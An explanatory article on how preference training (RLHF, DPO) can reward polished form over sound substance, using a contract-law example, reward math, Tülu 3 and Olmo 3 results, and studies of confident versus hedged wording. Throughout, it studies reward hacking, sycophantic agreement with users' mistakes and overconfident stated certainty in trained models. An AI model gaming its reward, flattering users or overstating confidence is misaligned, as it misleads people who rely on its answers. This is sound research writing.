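# How preference training affects reasoning and polish in expert answers

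## How preference training works and how it can reward form

Preference-based post-training trains a language model on judgements about which answers are better. It follows pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for ChatGPT. The judgements come from raters, who are people who compare or score answers, or, in much current practice, from a second language model called a judge model. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a developer could hardly release a good model after late 2023 without such a preference stage.

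How preference training changes an answer is less settled. Lambert describes the change as mostly one of style, with a smaller gain in capability, and argues in an appendix that style matters because the way information is presented is bound up with the information itself. That is a fair point for someone who wants advice on sleeping better, but someone with a legal problem also needs the answer to be right, and following an answer that reads well could still lose them the case.

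### Two answers to one contract question

In an invented question under English law, a seller offers a machine by letter. On Monday the buyer posts a letter of acceptance. On Tuesday the buyer receives an email withdrawing the offer, and on Wednesday the buyer's letter reaches the seller. Is there a contract?

The plain answer is, "Yes, there is. An acceptance sent by post takes effect when it is posted, so the contract was formed on Monday and the withdrawal came too late."

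The polished answer has a courteous opening, a small timeline, and headings for issue, rule, application and conclusion. The rule it gives is that an acceptance takes effect only when it reaches the seller. It applies this rule correctly to the dates and concludes that there is no contract. However, the rule governs only some acceptances, such as those made by telephone, and not the letter in this case.

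Form, or polish, means the features of an answer that can change while its claims and reasoning stay the same: layout, tone, fluency and padding. Substance is whether the answer finds the right issues, states the right rules and facts, applies them correctly and reaches a conclusion they support. The polished answer's only failure of substance is the governing rule, which is the part a lay reader is least able to check.

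Length and caution can each be form or substance. Suppose the plain answer had a third sentence warning that the postal rule doesn't apply if the offer required notice to actually reach the seller. That sentence would be substance because it could reverse the result, whereas a third sentence restating the dates would be padding. The same distinction applies to hedges, which are words such as "may" or "it is arguable" that lower the expressed certainty of a claim. A hedge about whether post was a reasonable way to accept this offer gives the client useful information, but hedging every line only affects the tone. A count of words or hedges therefore measures neither form nor substance on its own. Whether raters like hedges at all is a separate empirical question.

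### From comparisons to a reward

Lambert traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so developers first train it to imitate good answers to many kinds of request. This training is still next-word prediction, but on better-chosen text. The resulting model, called the reference model, is the starting point for all the later steps.

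Next come the comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better. Developers then fit a reward model to many such choices, usually by taking a language model and giving it a final layer that outputs one number, the reward $r$. The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

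The predicted probability that raters prefer one answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. The higher-scoring answer is predicted to win 62% of the time when the difference is 0.5 and 73% when it is 1. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual choice for each pair.

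Preference data don't record why a rater chose an answer. A rater who picked the polished answer for its headings and a rater who picked it because they believed its rule produce the same data. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different rewards fit the same comparisons, and that a feature unrelated to quality can be indistinguishable from one that is related to it. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't solve this problem.

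### Training the model against the reward

The model under training, which the literature calls the policy, now writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process can wander into nonsense that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the policy $\pi$ maximises

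$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ an answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes them than the reference model did. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving: a small $\beta$ lets the reward pull hard.

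If the policy could be any probability distribution at all, this problem would have an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Divide through by $\beta$ and fold the reward into the logarithm. What remains is, up to a constant and with the sign reversed, the KL divergence between the policy and a reweighted copy of the reference model. A divergence is smallest, namely zero, when its two arguments are the same. So the best policy is that reweighted copy:

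$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Real training only approximates this optimum.

The formula has two consequences that matter for legal answers. First, it multiplies the probability that the reference model gives each answer, so an answer that the reference model would never write keeps a probability of zero, however good it is. Second, the policy depends on the size of the rewards as well as their ranking. As Lamparth and colleagues note, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers alike can still produce different policies.

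There is also a route without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in May 2023, runs the formula backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

and when this goes into the Bradley–Terry formula for two answers to one prompt, the awkward $Z(x)$ appears on both sides and cancels. What is left is a quantity that one can compute from the policy and the reference model alone. Training then consists of widening the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer in how far each has gained or lost probability since the start. By Lambert's reading of the comparisons, DPO ends up slightly behind reinforcement learning, and developers use it widely anyway because it is simple and because the data usually matter more than the algorithm. For the balance of form and substance the choice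 of route changes little in principle. Both start from the same comparisons and aim at the same optimum, so a lean in the comparisons reaches the policy either way.

Many developers add another kind of reinforcement learning, on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. No program can check the answer in a memo on whether a contract exists, so training for that kind of work relies heavily on preference judgements.

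### When a model does the rating

AI feedback changes the source of the comparisons and leaves the rest of the machinery alone. A judge model reads two answers and names a winner and a loser, and the reward model or DPO takes the verdict as if a rater had given it. Lambert reports that most of the popular datasets for DPO and its relatives now come about this way. (In a further variant the judge scores an answer against a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria.)

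Opinion differs on whether this helps. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, see a case for supervision by explicit rules or by models, since it need not inherit human raters' biases. Lambert points out that judge models have their own biases, towards longer answers and answers that resemble their own writing. A judge model isn't subject to fatigue and costs little per comparison, but if it hasn't learned the postal rule, or doesn't apply it, it will choose between the two contract answers based on their other differences.

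### Why a hurried comparison leans towards form

A rater can see headings, fluency and an assured tone within seconds, but to judge which rule governs a posted acceptance, the rater must already know it or look it up, and then read both answers again. If the rater has no time to check and two answers are equally polished, the sound one wins half the time, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives soundness a worth of zero. If the rater notices the error in about one comparison in four and guesses in the others, the sound answer wins about 62% of such pairs, which is a worth of 0.5. Raters notice layout every time, so the reward can favour form even if no rater prefers wrong answers.

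Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite sixty years of behavioural research that supports the same conclusion. People often have no settled preference to report and form one on the spot from whatever is salient, and time pressure encourages snap judgements. According to *Position*, ratings deserve trust when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, their views are stable, and the rating task doesn't distort those views. Many comparisons with a clear difference in quality plausibly meet these conditions. The paper's own data concern values and harm, not technical correctness, so applying its argument to contract law is an inference. That inference seems safe for lay raters but is much weaker for a contract lawyer, who would spot the wrong rule immediately.

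According to Lambert, preference training makes models wordy because a long answer can feel more thorough and trustworthy to someone evaluating it quickly.

Hiring more raters reduces the effect of independent errors, which cancel out in a large sample, but it does not remove a bias that the raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how a shared bias passes through the Bradley–Terry fit into the reward differences and then into the odds of the trained policy. The size of this effect in deployed systems has not been measured.

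One objection is that polish may be evidence of substance. People who know the law often write about it well, so a rater who can't check the legal rule may reasonably judge an answer by how carefully it is presented. Whether this works depends on how closely polish and substance are correlated in the answers the model already writes.

### One formula, three outcomes

In an invented example, every answer is either sound or unsound, and either polished or plain. Polish adds 1 to the reward and $\beta$ is 0.5, so polish multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{2}$, about 7.4. The reward for soundness and the reference model's mix of answers vary.

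In case (a), the four types of answer are equally common at the start and soundness adds 0.5 to the reward, which multiplies a sound answer's probability by a further $e^{1}$, about 2.7. Case (b) has the same start, but soundness adds nothing to the reward. In case (c), soundness also adds nothing, but the reference model tends to be plain when it is right and polished when it is wrong.

| Type of answer | (a) before | (a) after | (b) before | (b) after | (c) before | (c) after |
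|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, plain | 25% | 8.7% | 25% | 6.0% | 40% | 9.5% |
| Sound, polished | 25% | 64.4% | 25% | 44.0% | 10% | 17.6% |
| Unsound, plain | 25% | 3.2% | 25% | 6.0% | 10% | 2.4% |
| Unsound, polished | 25% | 23.7% | 25% | 44.0% | 40% | 70.5% |
| All sound answers | 50% | 73% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 27% |
| All polished answers | 50% | 88% | 50% | 88% | 50% | 88% |

Polish rises from 50% to 88% in all three cases. Soundness improves in (a), stays the same in (b) and falls by nearly half in (c). It falls in (c) even though the raters did not reward errors, because they preferred polished answers regardless of soundness, and most of the polished answers were wrong.

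Case (a) is the benign possibility. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves a stronger version of it, that if the reward equals true quality, the exponential reweighting shifts the whole distribution of answers towards higher quality. That condition is demanding, but improvement doesn't require it. In (a), sound answers still gain even though the reward counts polish twice as much as soundness.

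Shapira and colleagues give the general rule behind (c). The change in how often any trait appears equals the covariance, among the reference model's answers, between the trait and the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$, divided by $Z$. A trait associated with high reward therefore becomes more common, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. When the reward has only a weak influence, a trait becomes more common if answers with it have a higher average reward than answers without it. In (c), sound answers have an average reward of 0.2 and unsound ones 0.8, so sound answers must become less common.

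The same rule answers the objection about honest evidence. If the starting mix of (c) is reversed, so that the model is usually polished when it is right, sound answers rise from 50% to 73% even though the reward still gives soundness no value. They rise because polish is good evidence of soundness in that mix, and the reward favors polish. A reward that does value soundness may still not be enough to increase it. With the original mix of (c) and soundness worth 0.5, sound answers start and end at 50%.

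Shapira and colleagues looked for this kind of tilt in public reward models, but towards agreement with the user rather than polish. They took factual questions, added a mistaken belief held by the user, and had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The correcting answers had the higher average reward for most prompts, but the agreeing answers did for roughly 30 to 40% of them. They then sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Sampling more answers increased agreement with the mistake on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward, and reduced it on the others.

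A win rate, the share of comparisons in which one model's answer beats another's, barely separates the three cases. If the same raters compared the trained model with the reference model, the trained one would win 61% of the time in (a) and 59% in both (b) and (c). To tell which case has occurred, someone has to mark the legal content separately from the writing. With real models, nobody knows in advance how much raters value soundness, or how form and substance are related in the starting model's answers. Researchers can investigate both through training experiments, blind comparisons by lawyers and marked examinations.

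### When the reward keeps rising and quality does not

Reward hacking is raising the training score without improving what it was meant to measure, or while making it worse. Cases (b) and (c), in which average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.88, are examples if the developers meant the reward to track sound advice.

The invented example assumes that the reward model stays equally reliable. In practice, the policy drifts towards answers unlike any that the raters compared, and the reward model's scores for those answers are unreliable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of this drift in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then trained policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first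 and later fell, while the score from the smaller models kept rising. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed $d(a-b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The decline was smaller with larger reward models and more comparisons. A KL penalty acted much like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

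That finding has held up, with qualifications. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in quality with DPO and two related methods, using summaries of Reddit posts judged by GPT-4. When the limit on how far models could move from their starting point was loose, they did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse, and the weaker models relied more on length, the simplest feature available. The evidence on the KL penalty is mixed. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes runs that stayed stable with the penalty, while a method without a reference model over-optimised. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) observes that earlier work mostly took the flawed reward as given and did not examine how much movement a given quantity of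 preference data can support. The 2022 and 2024 experiments both used a model's judgment as the measure of true quality, so they are not direct evidence about the substance of expert answers.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats wordiness, flattering agreement and fabricated reasoning as complementary ways for the score to diverge from the real aim. If so, blocking one may push training toward another, and Lamparth and colleagues observed this. They trained a small Llama model against a public reward model and subtracted points for length. The answers got shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident, and accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions while holding steady on multiple-choice ones. Training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage rather than the preference training itself.

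Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can rule out such a swap. Ruling it out requires examining what the trained model writes and tracking accuracy and several surface features together. They surveyed 30 published methods for removing this kind of bias, and none was reported with enough evidence to show that the bias was gone and had not just moved.

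## Openly documented models before and after the preference stage

Most developers publish scores only for the finished model, so outsiders can't separate the effects of different training stages. But the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, releases copies of its models saved after imitation training, after the preference stage, and after a final round of reinforcement learning, mostly on checkable tasks. Comparing the first two copies shows the effect of the preference stage.

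The institute has done this for two families of models, Tülu 3 in 2024 and Olmo 3 in late 2025, both trained with DPO. Lambert worked on both. His textbook describes the effect of preference training as mostly stylistic, but the newer results fit that description rather badly.

### Tülu 3: a judge model picks the better answer

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion (8B), 70B and 405B parameters. For most of the preference data, they collected four models' answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen answer in each pair, and a random lower-scoring one became the rejected answer. The 8B model trained on about 271,000 preference pairs.

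The chat win rate below comes from AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares each answer with a baseline model's and a statistical correction offsets the advantage of longer answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 reasoning tasks, and MATH consists of competition problems. Each cell gives three percentages, measured after imitation training, after the preference stage, and at the end of training.

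| Tülu 3 model | Chat win rate | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 65.9 → 68.7 → 68.2 | 69.7 → 68.7 → 69.0 | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 |
| 70B | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 78.9 → 83.3 → 83.1 | 82.6 → 84.8 → 85.0 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 |
| 405B | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 | 84.4 → 86.6 → 87.0 | 88.0 → 88.8 → 88.6 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |

The preference stage raised the chat win rate by 19 to 23 points at every size, and raised no other score in the table by more than 11 points. The 405B model got worse at competition maths while its chat win rate rose from 30% to 50%. The 8B model scored slightly lower on BIG-Bench Hard and on writing code, but its score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, rose from 46.8 to 56.1, which looks like a gain in substance.

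Lambert and colleagues had to search for even these gains. On an early version of the model, they tried eleven combinations of algorithm and settings with one public preference dataset, and only two beat the starting model's average score. They also made preference pairs specifically for maths and for code, but neither set improved scores in its own subject.

### Olmo 3: pairs that need no rater

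In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained Think models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly. For the Think models' preference pairs, a model with 32 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen3 family wrote the chosen answers, and a much smaller one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected answers. Nobody compared the answers in each pair.

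Always choosing the larger model's answer can teach more than how to sound like a bigger model, even if nobody labeling the pairs knows contract law. Suppose, for illustration, that the large model gets questions like the one about posted acceptance right 80% of the time, the small one gets them right 30% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the large model is right in 56% of pairs, and only the small one in 6%. So when exactly one answer is sound, it is the chosen one about 90% of the time, compared with 62% for the hurried rater. In Bradley–Terry terms, soundness is now worth 2.2 instead of 0.5.

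However, large models also write longer answers. In a fifth of the unfiltered pairs, the chosen answer was longer by at least about 560 tokens (words or pieces of words). Training on such pairs rewards length along with soundness. And if both models get the postal rule wrong equally often, a model trained on the pairs learns nothing about the rule from them.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), the paper behind this method, goes further and argues that the chosen answers can be weak as long as they are better than the rejected ones. Ettinger and colleagues report a result that supports this. Further imitation training on the large model's answers lowered an early 7B Think model's average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO with the same answers as the chosen half of each pair raised it to 72.9. If the model had learned only the style of the chosen answers, imitation should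 have worked too. But it could still have learned to avoid some fault of style in the tiny model's rejected answers, so the result doesn't completely rule out style as the explanation.

For the Instruct models, the team mixed strong-and-weak pairs with pairs judged by a GPT model, and added multi-turn conversations. They also dropped chat pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. In the next table, GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and AIME 2025 is a school mathematics competition with numerical answers. The values in each cell are in the same order as before.

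| Olmo 3 model | Chat win rate | MMLU | GPQA | BIG-Bench Hard | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 67.1 → 69.1 → 69.1 | 30.0 → 37.9 → 40.4 | 51.0 → 69.3 → 71.2 | 7.2 → 20.4 → 32.5 |
| Instruct 32B (version 3.1) | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 | 79.0 → 81.9 → 80.9 | 41.3 → 47.9 → 48.6 | 69.0 → 82.1 → 84.0 | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 |
| Think 7B | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 74.9 → 74.8 → 77.8 | 45.8 → 48.6 → 46.2 | 84.1 → 83.7 → 86.6 | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 |
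| Think 32B (version 3.0) | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 | 85.3 → 85.2 → 85.4 | 55.7 → 57.6 → 58.1 | 88.8 → 89.1 → 89.8 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 72.5 |

Chat win rates again rose by the most points at the preference stage. Because the tests had such different starting levels, odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) give a somewhat fairer comparison than points. In the 32B Instruct model, the preference stage multiplied the odds of winning a chat comparison by a little over 3 and the odds of solving an AIME problem by 3.4. It multiplied the odds of a correct answer by only 1.3 on GPQA and 1.2 on MMLU. In the 8B Tülu 3 model, it multiplied the odds by 3.6 for chat and 1.6 for MATH. Chat therefore improved much more than reasoning in Tülu 3. In the Olmo 3 Instruct models, competition maths improved about as much as chat, and knowledge improved far less than either.

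A chat win rate is evidently a bad proxy for reasoning, whether it rises or falls. In the final stage, the 32B Instruct model's chat win rate fell by ten points while its AIME score more than doubled, even though more than a quarter of the prompts were general chat or subject questions scored by a judge model. When the team ran the same stage for three times as long on the 32B Think model, its AIME score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 and its chat win rate fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

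### Changing only the preference data

Ettinger and colleagues also took one 7B Instruct model that had finished imitation training and trained it on different preference data. This is the closest either report comes to a controlled test of what models learn from preference pairs. AGIEval, in the table below, consists of questions from admission and other exams.

| Preference data | Chat win rate | MMLU | GPQA | AGIEval | MATH | Code (LiveCodeBench) |
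|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 | 67.6 | 30.2 | 62.0 | 65.5 | 17.9 |
| GPT-judged, mostly capable models | 47.5 | 67.6 | 31.5 | 61.8 | 72.2 | 14.7 |
| GPT-judged, weak models included, worst answer rejected | 47.0 | 68.5 | 34.4 | 64.2 | 72.6 | 19.1 |
| Strong-and-weak pairs only | 46.1 | 68.7 | 35.5 | 64.6 | 79.1 | 22.0 |
| Strong-and-weak plus GPT-judged | 49.8 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 64.3 | 80.0 | 21.1 |

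When capable models had written most of the answers, training on the judge's choices doubled the chat win rate but left MMLU, GPQA and AGIEval roughly unchanged. Code scores fell, and maths was the only other area that clearly improved. Adding weak answers and always rejecting the worst one barely changed the chat win rate but raised most of the other scores. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the first result to a lack of contrast, because the chosen and rejected answers hardly differ in quality when every answer is good. The judge's choices may plausibly have then depended largely on style, though they don't test this.

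The differences are small enough for noise to matter. When the team repeated its tests on the same models, GPQA scores varied with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the GPQA gap between the two GPT-judged rows could be chance. The standard deviations for AGIEval and LiveCodeBench were 0.4 and 0.3, much smaller than the gaps on those tests. But repeating a test doesn't capture the variation between training runs. In Tülu 3, changing only the random seed for imitation training produced average scores from 70.0 to 72.6 for the 70B model.

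### Does preference training only change style?

The superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is hard to test because it doesn't precisely define terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities".

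Much of the evidence concerns imitation training. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that errors of style and format fell quickly with just 100 examples, while reasoning in maths and multi-step questions kept improving with more, so a model trained on 100 examples could look well trained and still get the answers wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, which learned form from a little imitation training and improved its reasoning through reinforcement learning. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), the researchers gave a base model only the superficial part of what later training adds. This was enough to make its answers safe and non-toxic, but the model still trailed the fully trained one on school maths and TruthfulQA.

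The Olmo 3 results contradict the claim taken literally, because a better tone doesn't solve competition problems with numerical answers. Two weaker versions of the claim are harder to dismiss.

The tests partly measure the form of an answer. During earlier training of Olmo 3, the team tried including the special markers that separate turns in a chat. The model then put these markers in its answers, and its score on school maths dropped from 49 to 0, mainly because the grading program could no longer find the answer. Lambert and colleagues likewise attribute many of the lowest scores in their comparisons to models that didn't follow the required format or repeated themselves. Some of the Instruct 7B model's 18-point rise on BIG-Bench Hard could therefore come from better formatting, though the report doesn't measure how much.

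Preference training may draw out abilities the model already has. The Instruct models began their imitation training from the Think models' imitation-trained version. At 7B, that version solved 57.6% of AIME problems by reasoning at length. Training it to answer directly lowered the figure to 7.2%. The preference stage then raised it to 20.4%, which looks more like recovering an ability than acquiring one.

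Length probably explains much of this, although the tables of scores by stage don't give answer lengths. An Instruct model has no separate space for reasoning, so any working has to go in the answer. Ettinger and colleagues found that preference training without a length filter made answers significantly longer. Filtering the pairs made answers shorter but also lowered maths scores, which suggests that some of the extra length was useful working. Even so, the shorter answers were almost uniformly preferred in the team's informal trials. The model with shorter answers also did better after the final stage, so the loss in maths wasn't permanent.

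The Think models are a fairer test, since they already reasoned at length before the preference stage. They gained less, about 5 points on AIME, 2 to 3 on GPQA and none on MMLU. When given up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem, they solved more of the problems at least once after DPO than before, which Ettinger and colleagues interpret as an expansion of what the model can do. That interpretation may be too strong, because reweighting the model's existing outputs can make a correct solution that appeared once in a thousand attempts appear once in twenty, which helps users even if the model has learned nothing new.

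Both teams chose data and settings partly by how their models scored on these same tests. The published gains therefore show what preference training can do after careful tuning, and taking them as its usual effect would be too generous.

### What the tests leave out

Neither team measured performance at any stage on a specialist written task, such as a legal memo, clinical assessment or scientific essay marked by an expert. MMLU includes questions on law and medicine, but the stage-by-stage tables average them with all its other subjects. AGIEval includes questions from the American law school admission test, which test reading and logic and require no legal knowledge. Only graduate-level science has a separate score, from GPQA.

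Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of an expert's work, because they identify the issue and list the correct answer among the options. In the contract example, a model choosing between "contract" and "no contract" will be right half the time by guessing, and it gets full marks even if it reaches "contract" through a rule that doesn't exist. The Olmo 3 team removed the Think models' reasoning and scored only their answers. The score also doesn't depend on whether the model adds the warning about offers that require actual notice.

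The saved copies are public, so other researchers could fill this gap. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) already compares answers to 263 prompts across the training stages of Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B to study how similar models' answers are. The same procedure would work with legal questions if lawyers marked the answers without knowing which stage produced them.

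## How raters and reward models treat confident and hedged wording

In the contract example, the warning about offers that require actual notice improves the answer but makes it sound less certain. A rater who dislikes uncertain wording might mark the answer down for it, and training on that rater's choices would teach a model to leave such warnings out. Since 2023 several groups have measured how raters and reward models respond to confident and uncertain wording. Their results only partly support the summary people often give, that "raters reward confidence".

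### Tone, stated confidence and calibration

"Confidence" covers three things that these studies measure separately. Tone is the wording, including hedges, which make a claim sound less certain, and boosters such as "clearly" or "certainly", which make it sound more certain. A plain statement has neither. Stated confidence is a figure that the model gives with its answer, such as "80% sure". Calibration is how closely those figures match how often the model is right. If a model is well calibrated, the claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

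Nobody can check calibration from a single answer. Suppose three models answer the same 100 contract questions and each gets 70 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% on all 100 | 70 | 25 points | 0.50 |
| B | 70% on all 100 | 70 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 90% on 50, 50% on the other 50 | 45 and 25 | 0 | 0.74 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, with answers grouped by confidence and each group weighted by its size. AUC, the area under a curve used to assess classifiers, is the chance that a random right answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model C's confidence figures help a client decide which answers to check, while Model B's don't, even though Model B is perfectly calibrated.

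A model's tone can be unrelated to its calibration. In the philosophical paper *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence in each answer, gets 35 right, and states every answer flatly. The model is perfectly calibrated, but someone who reads only its answers gets no warning that three in ten are wrong.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

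Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the model to write either authoritatively or cautiously and uncertainly. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and separate groups rated its overall quality and assertiveness. The researchers then checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

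| Instruction to the model | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in the authoritative answers about twice as often as in the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers marked errors in the authoritative answers less than a third as often as in the cautious ones. The instructions told the crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but judging by the reported pay, they typically spent under three minutes on a pair of answers. Telling the model to use complex language had no comparable effect on the number of factual errors the crowdworkers marked.

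The researchers acknowledge that their own marks are not an unbiased standard. Besides changing the tone, the instruction to be cautious tended to make answers shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain their lower true error rate. It doesn't explain why crowdworkers found more errors in the cautious answers even though those answers contained fewer.

Another of their tests suggests a reason. The researchers paired some answers with requests they had not been written for. Crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant but also as less factual, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Their general impression of the answer seems to have affected how they judged its facts.

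Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. That could mean raters like assertive answers or perceive good answers as assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models of equal rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence, since the models differed in other ways.

### Raters marked down hedges but did not favour boosters

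Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score replies to questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", using 30 common phrasings. Plain statements averaged a reward of 4.03, those that stressed certainty 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86.

They then searched four of the preference datasets behind that reward model and found slightly fewer boosters in the answers that raters had chosen, although they had expected more.

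| Wording | In chosen answers | In rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Boosters | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |

In direct comparisons, raters chose plain answers 9% more often than boosted ones. They chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. So the raters had a mild bias against hedges and no bias towards boosters.

This result is often overlooked. DeVilling writes that raters reward confidence and penalise restraint, but these data support only the claim about restraint. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) correctly reports that the reward model ranks plain statements highest.

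Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues partly supports the usual summary. They showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities with only the opening words of a model's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. Participants relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on boosted ones, and on hedged openings about 10% of the time. If readers take a plain sentence as a sign of certainty, then raters who prefer it to a hedged one do favour confidence in a sense, although adding "certainly" doesn't increase a model's reward.

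In the same paper, models trained with RLHF used more boosters than hedges, while models without it did the opposite. This can happen even though training favours plain statements over both. Under the exponential formula for the trained policy, if hedges lose more reward than boosters do, training makes hedges rarer relative to boosters.

The reward model favored plain statements over hedged ones far more strongly than the raters did. It scored the plain statements 5.9 points higher, which under the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that raters would choose them 99.7% of the time. Part of the difference comes from the test, because answers in the preference data also differ in content, length and much else, which dilutes the effect of a hedge. Still, the reward model may well have amplified a weak tendency among the raters.

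It is also uncertain whether the raters disliked hedges themselves. When the team gave multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, mostly with instructions to express their certainty, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and confidently worded ones 53%. If hedged answers in the preference data were also wrong more often, raters who cared only about correctness would have rejected more of them. Counting words in chosen and rejected answers can't show whether raters were reacting to the hedges or to the errors.

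### Stated confidence before and after preference training

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked two models commonsense questions before and after preference training, and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread out before preference training but clustered near the top afterwards, both in the model trained with DPO and in the one trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF.

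To find the cause, they added random confidence figures to answers from a benchmark for reward models. When two copies of an answer differed only in this figure, reward models consistently preferred the copy with high confidence (7 to 10) over the one with low confidence (0 to 3), whether the answer was good or bad. This doesn't contradict the finding about boosters, because the test never compared a high figure with no figure.

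Preference training had mixed effects on calibration in Leng and colleagues' experiments, although they say it makes calibration worse. For Llama 3 8B, ordinary PPO lowered the calibration error in nine of twelve comparisons. For Mistral 7B, the error rose more often than it fell, though by small amounts.

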